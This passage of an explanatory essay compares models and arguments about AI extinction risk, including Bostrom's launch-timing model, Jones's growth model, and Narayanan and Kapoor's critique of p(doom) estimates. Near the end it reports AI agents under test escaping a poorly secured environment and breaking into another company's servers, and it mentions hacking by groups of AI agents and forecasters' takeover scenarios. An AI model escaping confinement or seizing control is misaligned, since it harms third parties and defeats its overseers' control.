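Bostrom then adds three refinements. The first is a discount rate of 3% a year, which makes the 1,400 years worth about 33 undiscounted years and the 40 years worth about 18. The 1,400 years are then worth less than twice as much as the 40 that people already have.

The second refinement makes life after a successful launch twice as good as life now. The third gives each extra year less value the more years a person already has. Each row of the table adds one refinement to the row above. Throughout the table, safety research lowers the risk by 10% a year. The delays come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the break-even risks follow from its formulas.

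| Assumptions | Break-even risk, compared with never launching | Best delay if risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | 97% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Add a 3% discount rate | 44% | none | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Make later life twice as good | 72% | none | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Give extra years diminishing value | 61% | none | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

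Discounting greatly changes the break-even risk but changes the best delay by only about two years. The better life would be after launch, the sooner people should launch, but only up to a point. With a 3% discount rate and safety progress of 10% a year, people should wait for the risk to fall to about 34% even if life after launch would be infinitely good, because waiting improves their chance of living to enjoy it.

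The third refinement allows for people's caution. Bostrom points out that few people would flip a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. He uses estimates from health economics to make the value of a life proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74. Leaving discounting aside, someone with 40 years left would then refuse an even chance of 80 years or immediate death, but would accept if the prize were a little over 100 years. Many people would probably still want better odds.

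### Giving priority to people with less time

The best time to launch also differs from person to person. By the formula above, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, someone with eight years left should want to launch immediately, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait nearly 13 years. People who are poor or ill have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one.

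Many moral views give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. Bostrom argues that this weighting would favour an earlier launch, though he doesn't calculate how much earlier. One reply is that an 80-year-old has already had a full life, so the young should have priority because they could lose most of their lives. Giving them priority would favour a much longer delay.

Bostrom thinks this reply confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health, so they valued staying alive highly even in poor health.

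### Building AGI quickly, then pausing

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up when AGI first exists, because researchers can then test the actual system under controlled conditions and use its help. He assumes that the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three or four months, 25% a year for the following year, 5% or 10% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year after that.

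Suppose AGI is ten years away, launching it today would carry a 50% risk of extinction, and research lowers that risk by 5% a year until AGI arrives. The best plan is to pause for 1.3 years after it arrives, just long enough to benefit from the two periods of fast progress, and then launch at a risk of about 16%. If people could also choose when AGI arrives, the best plan would be to build it immediately, pause for the same 1.3 years, and launch at a risk of about 26%. They would accept ten percentage points more risk to get the benefits ten years sooner.

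Bostrom summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It is good advice only if people can stop once they have AGI. If they can't, building it immediately means launching with a 50% risk of catastrophe, while taking ten years means launching with a risk of about 30%. Bostrom thinks a pause is least likely to backfire if the leading developer uses up its lead on extra safety work, but he estimates that such leads last only a few months.

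Bostrom also warns that a government ban could become permanent, or could push AI work into the military or less cooperative countries. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

Tests could help people decide when to end the pause. In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the new system is, but a more dangerous system is more likely to fail a safety test. If AGI is five years away and safety research makes 5% progress a year until then, using the tests lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. The benefit depends on developers being willing to wait when a system fails.

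### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones asked when society should stop using a dangerous AI, a question he took up before estimating how much to spend on safety. He assumes that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year. He calls the risk figure "completely made up" and uses it to show how the trade-off between growth and risk works.

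A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 by the usual methods, roughly six times the $40,000 that an average person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of losing it is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption. Since AI adds 10% to consumption, people should keep using it. As they get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to their consumption, and they should stop using AI when that year is worth ten times what they consume, because the 1% risk then equals the 10% gain. If the yearly risk is 2%, the loss is already 12% at the start, and they shouldn't use AI at all.

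How soon they reach the stopping point depends on the curvature of the utility function, the same risk aversion that mattered so much in Growiec and Prettner's model. When it is 1, utility is logarithmic, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. The value of a year of life, as a multiple of annual consumption, is

6 + ln(c),

where c is consumption relative to today. It reaches 10 when ln(c) is 4, which makes people about 55 times richer. That takes 40 years at 10% growth, and the chance of surviving all 40 is e^(−0.4), or 67%.

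When risk aversion is 2, wellbeing has an upper limit and the value of a year of life is 7c − 1. That value reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%.

| Risk aversion | Years of using AI | Consumption when people stop | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

With a risk aversion of 2, an average American already has six-sevenths of the wellbeing that unlimited wealth could provide, so even infinite consumption would justify a one-off extinction risk of at most one in seven, or about 14%. Growiec and Prettner's threshold of 0.28% is much lower mainly because they assume that people start much closer to the maximum wellbeing.

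Jones finds that the answer changes again if AI also reduces mortality. Extra money matters less to people as they get richer, but extra years of life are the same kind of good that extinction would take away. If AI doubled people's remaining lives from 40 to 80 years without making them any richer, a 50% risk of extinction would leave their expected years of life unchanged, counting only those people and ignoring discounting. That is a much higher risk than infinite wealth could justify. Much of the difference between Bostrom's thresholds and Growiec and Prettner's therefore comes from what each expects AI to provide.

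Jones's simple model doesn't allow people to wait while AI becomes safer. Tom Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024), which summarizes and extends Jones's work, also considers a pause. After correcting an error in his code in August 2025, Houlden reported that a pause is best under some assumptions.

### Leaving out future generations

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who had long admired Bostrom's work on existential risk, was shocked by the paper. In his essay *Full speed ahead!*, he points out that Bostrom's earlier writing placed great weight on people in the far future. In 2013, Bostrom wrote that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. Häggström suspects that the person-affecting standpoint lets Bostrom publish reckless conclusions and then deny that he recommends them.

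In reply to similar criticism from readers, Bostrom has said that he doesn't regard the person-affecting standpoint as the whole of morality. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated view, and that it helps to study the parts separately. He also argues that governments act more as if they were trying to benefit their present citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live.

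This is a reasonable defence of the research, but even a modest concern for the future changes the results considerably. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 9.4 years, which leaves a risk of about 19% at launch. If people would give up a tenth of their expected lifespan for the sake of future generations, they could wait almost 20 years and launch at a risk of about 6%.

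Another reader asked what Bostrom's simplest model implies about killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. The average lifespan is the same as when there is a 97% chance that everyone dies, so the two options are equally good under the model. Most people would find the first option monstrous, but anyone who cares about humanity's survival has a reason to prefer it, because about 240 million people would survive.

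Bostrom answered that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, and that some people object to such unequal outcomes. Both points are plausible, but they rely on moral considerations that his model doesn't include.

### Other preferences and consent

Häggström also objects that most people want more than a long and pleasant life. He expects that if someone asked people what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in order to live to 1,000, most would reject the question rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%.

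Bostrom considers people's concern for their families. A grandmother might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they might want an earlier one for hers, and he thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. That may be true of wishes about the launch date, but not of a wish the family shares, such as wanting humanity to continue after they die.

The surgery comparison is weakest on consent, because a heart patient can refuse an operation but nobody could opt out of the launch of an AI that might kill everyone. Häggström accepts that requiring everybody's agreement would amount to a ban. He thinks developers should at least have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

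Someone who shares Bostrom's outlook could reply that a ban also imposes a risk of death on people who would have chosen the operation. This reply makes it harder to treat not building AI as neutral, but it doesn't give developers the right to choose for everyone else.

### Whether the benefits are real

A life expectancy of 1,400 years is at least as speculative as any p(doom). Bostrom considers it conservative, because it leaves out the possibility that AI would also prevent accidents or copy people's minds into computers. His argument doesn't depend on such long lifespans, since he also does the calculation with only 20 extra years. But even that calculation assumes that everyone gets those years if the launch doesn't kill them.

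Suppose a successful launch has only a 10% chance of giving people 1,400 years, and otherwise leaves them with the usual 40. They would then average 176 years, and the break-even risk would still be 77%. With a 3% discount rate, the break-even risk falls to about 7%. Someone who discounts the future and doubts the benefits could therefore reject a risk that is easily acceptable in Bostrom's simplest model.

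People might also live much longer without superintelligence. Bostrom considers a case where AGI is available now, the starting risk is 50%, and a breakthrough in ordinary medicine suddenly lowers death rates to the level he expects from superintelligence. The breakthrough lengthens the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 years if the discount rate is 1.5% instead of 3%. A good chance of such a breakthrough would be a strong reason to wait, but he doesn't estimate how likely one is.

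Finally, Bostrom argues that we could tolerate an even higher chance that superintelligence has the wrong goals, because some or all people might survive it. But if superintelligence, or the people who control it, kept everyone else in permanent misery, living longer would be worse than dying, and none of Bostrom's thresholds account for that possibility.

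## The view that the numbers are too unreliable to guide policy

Jones, Bostrom, and Growiec and Prettner all need a probability of catastrophe to get a recommendation from their models. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists from Princeton University, think nobody has a probability reliable enough for a government to use. They argued this in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology. They reissued the essay in 2026, when p(doom) was back in the news.

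They write that if the two of them announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would ask to see the evidence. They think people forget to ask for evidence when the percentage is about AI, because most percentages people see, such as an insurer's estimate of accident risk, come from a tested method. A percentage therefore sounds better founded than a worry expressed in words, even when it is only a guess.

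They object only to using these numbers in public policy. They accept that academics may study them and that companies and other private decision-makers may find them helpful. In the new introduction on AI as Normal Technology, they say they aren't accusing forecasters of trying to mislead anyone. Narayanan advises the LEAP panel and considers it extremely valuable.

### What a government owes the people it restricts

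When a government acts on a forecast, everyone has to live with the result, whether or not they accept the forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the government must therefore be able to explain the probability to the public, and that the explanation has to come from the forecaster. They base this on the liberal democratic principle that the state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

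Explanations matter more when a policy is burdensome, and more still when the burden falls much more heavily on some people than others. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is a restriction on open models, which developers release for anyone to download and modify. The people and companies who benefit from these models would have to give them up because of a speculative danger, and could fairly ask how anyone arrived at its probability. A forecast could turn out to be right and still not justify the restriction, if nobody could have given a sceptic a reason to believe it.

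Narayanan and Kapoor also put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, though the principle of legitimacy doesn't by itself determine who should bear it. They say these people must answer the suspicion that their estimates are too high, and they set aside reasons the estimates might be too low. This is reasonable if leaving AI companies alone imposes nothing on anybody. But if AI might kill people who never agreed to the risk, those people can also ask for a justification, and the belief that the risk is negligible is as controversial as the belief that it is 10%. Governments already restrict some things before anyone has proved them dangerous. For example, a company can't sell a new medicine, even to patients willing to take the risk, until it has given regulators evidence that the medicine is safe.

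### The missing reference class

Narayanan and Kapoor identify three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic: past frequencies, a trusted theory, or the judgement of a forecaster with a good record.

Car insurers estimate risk from how often similar drivers, perhaps those in the same city, have had accidents. This set of cases is called a reference class. Choosing different drivers might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. Political events are harder to classify. Tetlock thinks comparisons with past cases help, but he has pointed out that Greece's possible exit from the euro in 2015 could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency, each with its own frequency.

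Narayanan and Kapoor accept that past events may help forecast politics, but they consider AI extinction far less like anything in the past. Other writers have compared it to the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Most of the uncertainty is about whether anyone can build superintelligence and whether people would lose control of it, and none of these comparisons answers either question.

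One reader of AI as Normal Technology proposed encounters between societies with very unequal technology, such as the Spanish and the Aztecs, as another reference class. These cases suggest what can happen when a much stronger group meets a weaker one. But using them assumes that AI will act as a separate group with its own aims, which is one of the main things sceptics doubt.

People who argue about AI call this exchange of comparisons "reference class tennis". Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* points out that choosing a frequency is no easier than thinking about the question in any other way, because one still needs a reason to prefer that frequency to the others. This problem applies to low estimates as much as to high ones. Amanda Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), a popular article that draws on Narayanan and Kapoor, notes that religions have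 predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and have been wrong every time. That record is a poor reference class, because anyone still alive to count the predictions would find that they had all failed.

### Why asteroids are different

A good theory can give a probability without a long record of similar events. Narayanan and Kapoor take an example from a Sherlock Holmes story, in which a thief looks for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon. If nobody knows which bust holds the jewel, Holmes can give each a one in six chance without any statistics on jewel thieves.

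They think asteroids are the one threat to humanity's survival for which a calculation of this kind works. Scientists have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls as the energy rises, so they can estimate how often much larger asteroids hit the Earth, including sizes nobody has ever observed hitting it. Scientists have also used data from nuclear weapons tests and a few assumptions from physics to estimate how big an impact would raise enough dust to darken the sky and end farming worldwide. The risk is the frequency of impacts at least that big.

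The same procedure can fail badly when people are involved. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal applies it to terrorism. Researchers had found that deaths in more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years followed a power law, meaning that the chance of an attack killing at least x people is proportional to x raised to a fixed negative power. Extending that pattern to the whole human race gives a three-in-a-billion chance that a terrorist attack causes extinction in the next 50 years.

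The blogger advises readers not to take this result very seriously. The data cover attacks of up to a few thousand deaths, so the pattern would have to hold across a further seven powers of ten. The exponent also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the years, and across seven powers of ten that difference changes the answer by a factor of about 30 billion. Attackers can also become more ambitious or find better weapons, so scientists have much better grounds for extending the pattern for asteroids.

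For AI there is no pattern to extend. Some researchers have tried to estimate how much computing power AGI would need by assuming it would need about as much as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find this assumption much weaker than those in the asteroid calculation. The assumption also has no bearing on whether people would stay in control. Carlsmith's six premises don't provide the required theory either, because he chose each probability using his own judgement.

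People may still have reason to expect superhuman AI even if they can't give a reliable probability. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi has called the claim that it is likely by 2030 baseless, because nobody can say exactly what operations a machine would have to carry out to build one smarter than us, and anybody who could would already have done so. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, replies that by the same reasoning, nobody could ever have had grounds to expect an invention before somebody knew how to make it. Engineers often do have grounds, such as steady progress on the parts of a problem, although these rarely yield an exact probability.

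### Trusting the forecaster instead

Without frequencies or a theory, a forecaster can still ask people to trust her judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that forecasters' judgements differ too much for that. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. A quarter of the superforecasters gave figures so low that they look like zero on the organisers' graph.

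Narayanan and Kapoor were also unimpressed by the forecasters' written reasons. Some forecasters imagined an AI persuading the operators of critical systems to hand over control. Others imagined it accidentally killing everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster, or leaving for space to find resources. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such speculation, but they see no special knowledge in it that would make a forecaster's hunch better than anyone else's.

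Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster's success on other questions is no reason to trust her estimate of the risk of AI extinction, because extinction is too different from the events in anyone's record. Similarly, if someone who had called every recent election correctly predicted that aliens would arrive next year, that prediction alone would give us no reason to expect them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare dangers. In their example, two forecasters, F and G, predict different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that he never goes below 1%, so he gives 1% to an event with a one in a million chance. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that F would get the better score under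 one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

These enormous numbers come partly from the setup. Because F and G predict different events, luck on the ordinary questions hides the tiny difference in skill. If they predicted the same events, their scores would differ only on the 1% of events where G rounds up, and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough under either rule. Asking only about unlikely events would be quicker still. If G gives 1% to 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, his figures are probably too high, because if each event really had a 1% chance, there would be only a 5% chance that none happened. Distinguishing one in 10,000 from one in a million this way would take about 30,000 events.

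Organisers could therefore identify a forecaster who habitually gives 1% to things that almost never happen. But even with more data on floods and bank failures, they couldn't show that someone who judges those rare events well also judges AI well. This is the stronger part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

### Reasons to expect the numbers to be wrong

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and then spend their time with colleagues who agree. Among people who work on AI safety, a high p(doom) can signal commitment. Many forecasters belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and takes existential risk very seriously, so the people who choose to make these forecasts may be more worried than average.

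They also blame the scoring. The forecasting website Metaculus uses the logarithmic rule, which gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. Someone whose estimate is a wide range therefore has a reason to report a number near the top of it.

That last effect isn't necessarily an error. Under a good scoring rule, a forecaster whose estimate is a wide range should report its mean, which the highest values pull up. Narayanan and Kapoor say the median may be closer to what people think of as a true belief, but the mean is the right number for making a decision, as the parking example showed.

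People can overestimate a risk out of misplaced modesty, by treating their ignorance about it as a reason to think it fairly likely. In an example from titotal, a man called Ed is asked for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a huge eruption in the next 50 years. He knows nothing about volcanoes, thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't, and says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his answer is about 700 times too high.

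Estimates also depend on how the question is asked. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for percentages, their median for extinction from AI was 2%, but when it showed people examples of rare events and asked for a "1 in X" chance, the median was 1 in 30 million. Earlier estimates may also influence later ones. Once a well-known person has said 5%, others may treat that as the moderate answer and stay near it. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that the same could happen in future tournaments that reward people for predicting each other's answers, because everyone can now look up the medians from 2022.

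Other errors, such as the multiple-stage fallacy, make estimates too low. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, by supposing that he had to survive six stages with a 50% chance at each. Trump won the nomination, and Silver later accepted that his estimate had been far too low. People may also assume that the future will resemble the present, or avoid thinking about evidence that would frighten them. The blogger thinks the resulting uncertainty is so great that estimates of existential risk confuse more than they inform. That is a reason to distrust low estimates such as 0.01% as well as high ones such as 10%, but it doesn't justify treating the risk as zero.

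### Whether words would do better

In 2023 Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is about a thousand times too high for a techno-optimist, which implies a limit of about 0.015%. They object that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which officials then turn back into vague fears. They would rather people stated their fears plainly, as the American non-profit Center for AI Safety did in a one-sentence statement in 2023. They disagreed with the statement but admired its bluntness.

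Molly Hickman, who works at Metaculus, replies that words are even easier to misread. She cites a study in which 23 NATO officers assigned a wide range of probabilities to the same everyday phrases. When Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "negligible", they are making a forecast too, and a reader can't tell whether they mean 1% or one in a billion. They also claim that restricting AI would increase existential risk, and Hickman asks by how much. Like Grace, she argues that people who refuse to give a number still rely on an unstated estimate.

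Hickman's argument shows that officials can't avoid judging how likely a disaster is, but it doesn't show that the published numbers are good judgements. A government could accept the argument and still have no reason to use an estimate of 3% rather than 0.3%.

She also defends changes in the estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor see as a sign of unreliability. In December 2021, when newspapers disagreed about whether Russia would invade Ukraine, the combined forecast on Metaculus was 34%. It rose to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. Readers could learn something from the rise that they could not have learned from a single estimate. But everyone could see Russia moving troops, and the question was settled within three months. If the median estimate for AI extinction rises from 5% to 10%, that may show that researchers are more worried, but not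 whether they have good reason to be.

### Predictions as power and as conversation

In *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced* (2026), Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, advises readers who hear that AI may destroy humanity to ask who is making the prediction, what evidence supports it and who gains if people believe it. She regards many predictions as attempts to gain power. In Next Big Idea Club's *The Future Is Too Important to Leave to the Algorithms*, she tells of an astrologer whom Louis XI of France planned to kill. When the king asked the astrologer to predict his own death, he said he would die three days before the king. Louis let him live because he believed the prediction, whether or not it had any basis in astrology.

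Véliz argues that predictions about society, unlike those about the weather, can change what happens. The Maybe's *Beware the AI Prophets*, the notes to a podcast interview with her, gives the example of an executive who says that AI will soon do your job. If enough companies believe him, they buy his product and reorganise around it, which makes the forecast come true. Predictions of extinction fit this pattern less well, because people who believe that AI may kill them might give up, but they might also take precautions that make the prediction false. Véliz told The Irish Times that she expects fear to do harm, because frightened people can become paralysed or give power to undeserving people who promise them safety.

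Véliz's questions are useful for deciding whom to trust, but they can't show that a number is wrong. A person with something to gain may still be right, and an investor who puts the risk at zero also has interests. Véliz calls everyone "clueless", but she also thinks the superforecasters' low estimates are probably closer to the truth than the high ones, which implies that people aren't entirely clueless.

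Even an accurate number may not help much. Harford retells a story about a large maker of mainframe computers whose planners forecast the world's demand for computing power. The forecast may have been accurate, but the planners hadn't considered that people might get that power from laptops and games consoles. They needed to discuss what kind of computers people would use, and focusing on total demand let them avoid that discussion. Harford suspects that exchanging p(doom) figures likewise takes the place of discussing how to regulate AI, protect jobs or stop AI from killing everyone.

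He is probably right about many of these exchanges, particularly when nobody asks what the speaker means by doom. Forecasting panels do better because participants have to write down their reasons, which gives two people who say 1% and 20% something specific to argue about. The planners were wrong to stop once they had a number.

### What they would do instead

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to use forecasts of nearer, more ordinary things, such as how AI will affect jobs or how much armies will spend on it. These questions come up repeatedly, so forecasters can build a relevant track record. But the questions must be defined carefully. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed, but only because the question defined intelligence by results in graduate exams, which they think are a poor guide even to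 whether AI will replace workers.

To address extinction risk, they recommend policies that suit a range of possible risks and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. In a later paper, *AI as Normal Technology*, they propose that governments try to reduce uncertainty about AI and make society more resilient to accidents and attacks.

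Narayanan and Kapoor develop this in AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, a follow-up to the reissued essay. They believe people like Coxon are sincere but mistaken, and that these warnings draw attention away from better-supported dangers. Coxon's resignation got far more coverage than the hacking by groups of AI agents that came to light that summer. They want a "big tent" movement whose conception of safety doesn't centre on superintelligence and extinction.

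Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the people they criticise that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes. In 2019 a panel convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that preparing properly would cost $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. Governments have ignored most of the recommendations made by at least 11 high-level panels since the swine flu pandemic of 2009. Narayanan and Kapoor think preparation for a very large cyberattack is even worse, because security experts don't try to model one. AI increases both dangers, whether or not anyone builds superintelligence.

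Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* also recommends studying particular routes to disaster, and catastrophes short of extinction. It cites a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that a nuclear war started by AI couldn't cause extinction because there aren't enough usable warheads. Such a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people, or even billions. But no war has killed a billion people, so officials would again have no reference class for estimating how likely one is.

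The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, argues in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* against labeling some risks "speculative" and then giving them a lower priority. Aryeh Englander made a related objection in a comment on the original essay, in the newsletter then called AI Snake Oil. If nobody can estimate the risk, he asked, how can Narayanan and Kapoor be confident that restrictions are unnecessary and would probably increase that risk? He was happy with policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also help if it is high.

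Englander's objection seems right. Testing a policy only against a negligible risk rules out every precaution that would be worthwhile at 5% but wasteful at 0.001%. The problem remains in Narayanan and Kapoor's later paper, where they argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, comparable to electricity or the internet. How much that should worry a government depends on how likely AI is to be normal. They call normal AI the median outcome but say they haven't tried to quantify the probabilities.

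Englander's objection doesn't support restrictions, and he didn't claim that it did. Another reader replied that restricting or stopping AI could also have enormous downsides. Both sides need some reason for their proposals beyond uncertainty about the danger.

### What the numbers can still be used for

Suppose a government bans open models and gives as its only reason that experts put the risk of extinction at 10%. A company that loses its business could ask why the figure isn't 0.1%, and the government could cite only the experts' opinions. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is convincing in this case, but it applies less well to decisions that don't restrict anyone, such as how to divide a research budget between asteroids, pandemics and AI. The official in charge has to compare these dangers somehow. If she ignores every danger that lacks a reliable probability, she will give the money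 to asteroid research, because asteroid risk is the easiest to calculate.

Governments can also justify restrictions without relying on anyone's p(doom). In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a poorly secured test environment and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. A rule requiring companies to confine such agents properly would limit what developers can do, but a minister could defend it by describing this incident. An estimate of extinction risk might have led her to look into the matter, even if she gives the public a different reason for the rule.

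Some policies also rely on a much weaker belief than the numbers people quote. Many reasonable people reject the claim that the risk is 10%, but rejecting the claim that it is above one in a million would take great confidence about a technology that nobody has built. Even LeCun's estimate leaves room for some spending on safety, so a government could justify a cheap, effective precaution to an optimist like him. Justifying a ban on advanced AI would require a belief he could reasonably reject.

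## The view that decisions need the effect of an action, not the total risk

Even if everyone trusted the same p(doom), they wouldn't know what to do about it. Suppose a doctor has one dose of a drug and two patients. One has an 80% chance of dying this year whether or not he takes the drug. The other has a 10% chance, which the drug would lower to 4%. The doctor should treat the patient with the lower risk, because the drug wouldn't help the other.

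Some people think p(doom) is misleading because no single person, company or government decides whether advanced AI will exist. They argue that each should ask how much its own actions would change the risk, which economists call thinking at the margin. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University who is optimistic about AI, has argued for this approach, and so has Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is far more pessimistic.

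### What Cowen claimed

Cowen set out his view in March 2023 in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. He argues that nobody can foresee what AI will do in the long run and, separately, that refusing AI wouldn't keep the world as it is.

He points out that nobody who saw the first printing presses had any real idea what they would lead to. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario for AI, including extinction, as unlikely. He also warns that people can argue themselves into pessimism, because it is easier to describe how everything might be destroyed than how a complicated new world would work.

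He argues that most living Americans have known only an unusual period of stability, in which their country dominated much of the world and technology didn't change radically. He expects AI to end the technological calm and thinks American dominance may end too, so he sees no "ongoing stasis" to choose. If upheaval is coming anyway, he would rather get AI's benefits in return, including its help against other threats to humanity. He adds that China may take the lead if America waits, and he sees no realistic chance of an international agreement.

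Cowen does not say in the post that nobody could stop AI. He urges his readers to "take the plunge", which would be odd advice if they had no choice. When The Free Press, a news site, reprinted the post as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, its editor wrote in the introduction that Cowen was arguing that the technology "cannot and will not be stopped". Cowen came closer to that view himself in a Bloomberg column that November, *Sam Altman's Ouster and the AI Safety Debate*, which Advisor Perspectives also carried. He proposed replacing the question about p(doom) with "We're not going to stop AI, so what should we do?" His answer was to work on making AI better and safer, and he had already funded some alignment research.

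Cowen's two claims are in tension. If nobody can foresee the long run, nobody can know that AI will reduce other dangers or that a Chinese lead would turn out worse. Yet in the column he says AI is more likely to lower total existential risk than to raise it, while admitting that there is no scientific way to measure this. Anyone who prefers one action to another must expect it to turn out better, so complete agnosticism would defeat the marginal argument as well as p(doom). Cowen does allow that people can predict short-term effects imperfectly. They could therefore judge a safety test or a new law by its early results, but they couldn't be confident about its effect on extinction.

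The end of stability also leaves more choices open than he suggests. A tenant whose lease is running out has to move, but she can still inspect the next flat before she signs. Similarly, people who can't keep the old world may still be able to choose how fast to build AI and what to check first.

### Why "we can't know" doesn't mean "it will be fine"

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, responded to Cowen's claim about uncertainty by accusing him of the "safe uncertainty fallacy", the argument that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. Alexander put his own probability of existential risk from AI at 33%, so he thought survival more likely than not, but he objected to treating ignorance as a reason to expect survival.

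He imagines that astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth. Nobody has any idea what it will do, but few people would conclude that they needn't worry. Listing a hundred possibilities, such as missionaries, traders or an empty wreck, and giving each a 1% chance wouldn't help, because the possibilities aren't equally likely and inventing more harmless ones could make the danger look as small as anyone liked.

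Alexander also rejects the rule that a danger counts as zero until somebody proves it. He recalls that early in the Covid-19 pandemic, doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, but nobody had studied the question yet, so there was also no evidence that it didn't.

He says that someone who was totally uncertain about a statement should give it 50%, so anyone who gives less needs a reason. This rule can't work in general, because someone who knew nothing about AI would have to give 50% each to extinction, lasting prosperity and no great change, which adds up to 150%. But his main point doesn't depend on the rule. He argues that "a distant possibility" is an estimate, and that Cowen should justify it.

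Cowen writes in his column that if traders expected disaster, they would demand a higher return for holding risky assets, and in November 2023 they didn't. He also finds that pessimists have rarely changed their own investments. He thinks investors could profit from a turbulent period that would probably precede extinction, even though a bet on extinction itself never pays out. This evidence is a fair reason to doubt a slow, visible collapse, but a much weaker reason to doubt a sudden one, which would leave investors no time to use their profits.

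Others accept much of what Cowen says but reach more cautious conclusions. *X-Risk Agnosticism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that society should spend something on investigating and reducing the risk of disaster unless someone can put it below perhaps one in a million. In For Our Posterity's *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Leopold Aschenbrenner agrees that "we're taking the plunge" and wants to focus on doing it intelligently. He thinks America must stay ahead of China but isn't on course to keep reliable control of the AI it is building. He adds that Cowen had wrongly called recent AI progress unpredictable too.

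### The argument as a formula

The marginal argument doesn't need Cowen's agnosticism, or his optimism. It extends the test for a worthwhile precaution to any choice between two actions, A and B. Write P(catastrophe | A) for the probability of catastrophe if someone does A. Then A is the better choice when

[P(catastrophe | B) − P(catastrophe | A)] × (loss from a catastrophe) > (cost of A − cost of B),

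where the costs are net of any other benefits. P(doom) doesn't appear. If A and B are the only possibilities, it is the average of the two risks, each weighted by how likely the action is:

p(doom) = P(A) × P(catastrophe | A) + P(B) × P(catastrophe | B).

Suppose an analyst thinks the risk is 8% if her government passes a law requiring licences for powerful AI systems and 12% if it doesn't. She thinks the law is as likely to pass as not, so her p(doom) is 10%. A colleague thinks the risk is 10% either way, so his p(doom) is also 10%. She expects the law to reduce the risk by a third, while he expects it to have no effect. If the law passes, her p(doom) will drop to 8%, though she has learned nothing new about AI.

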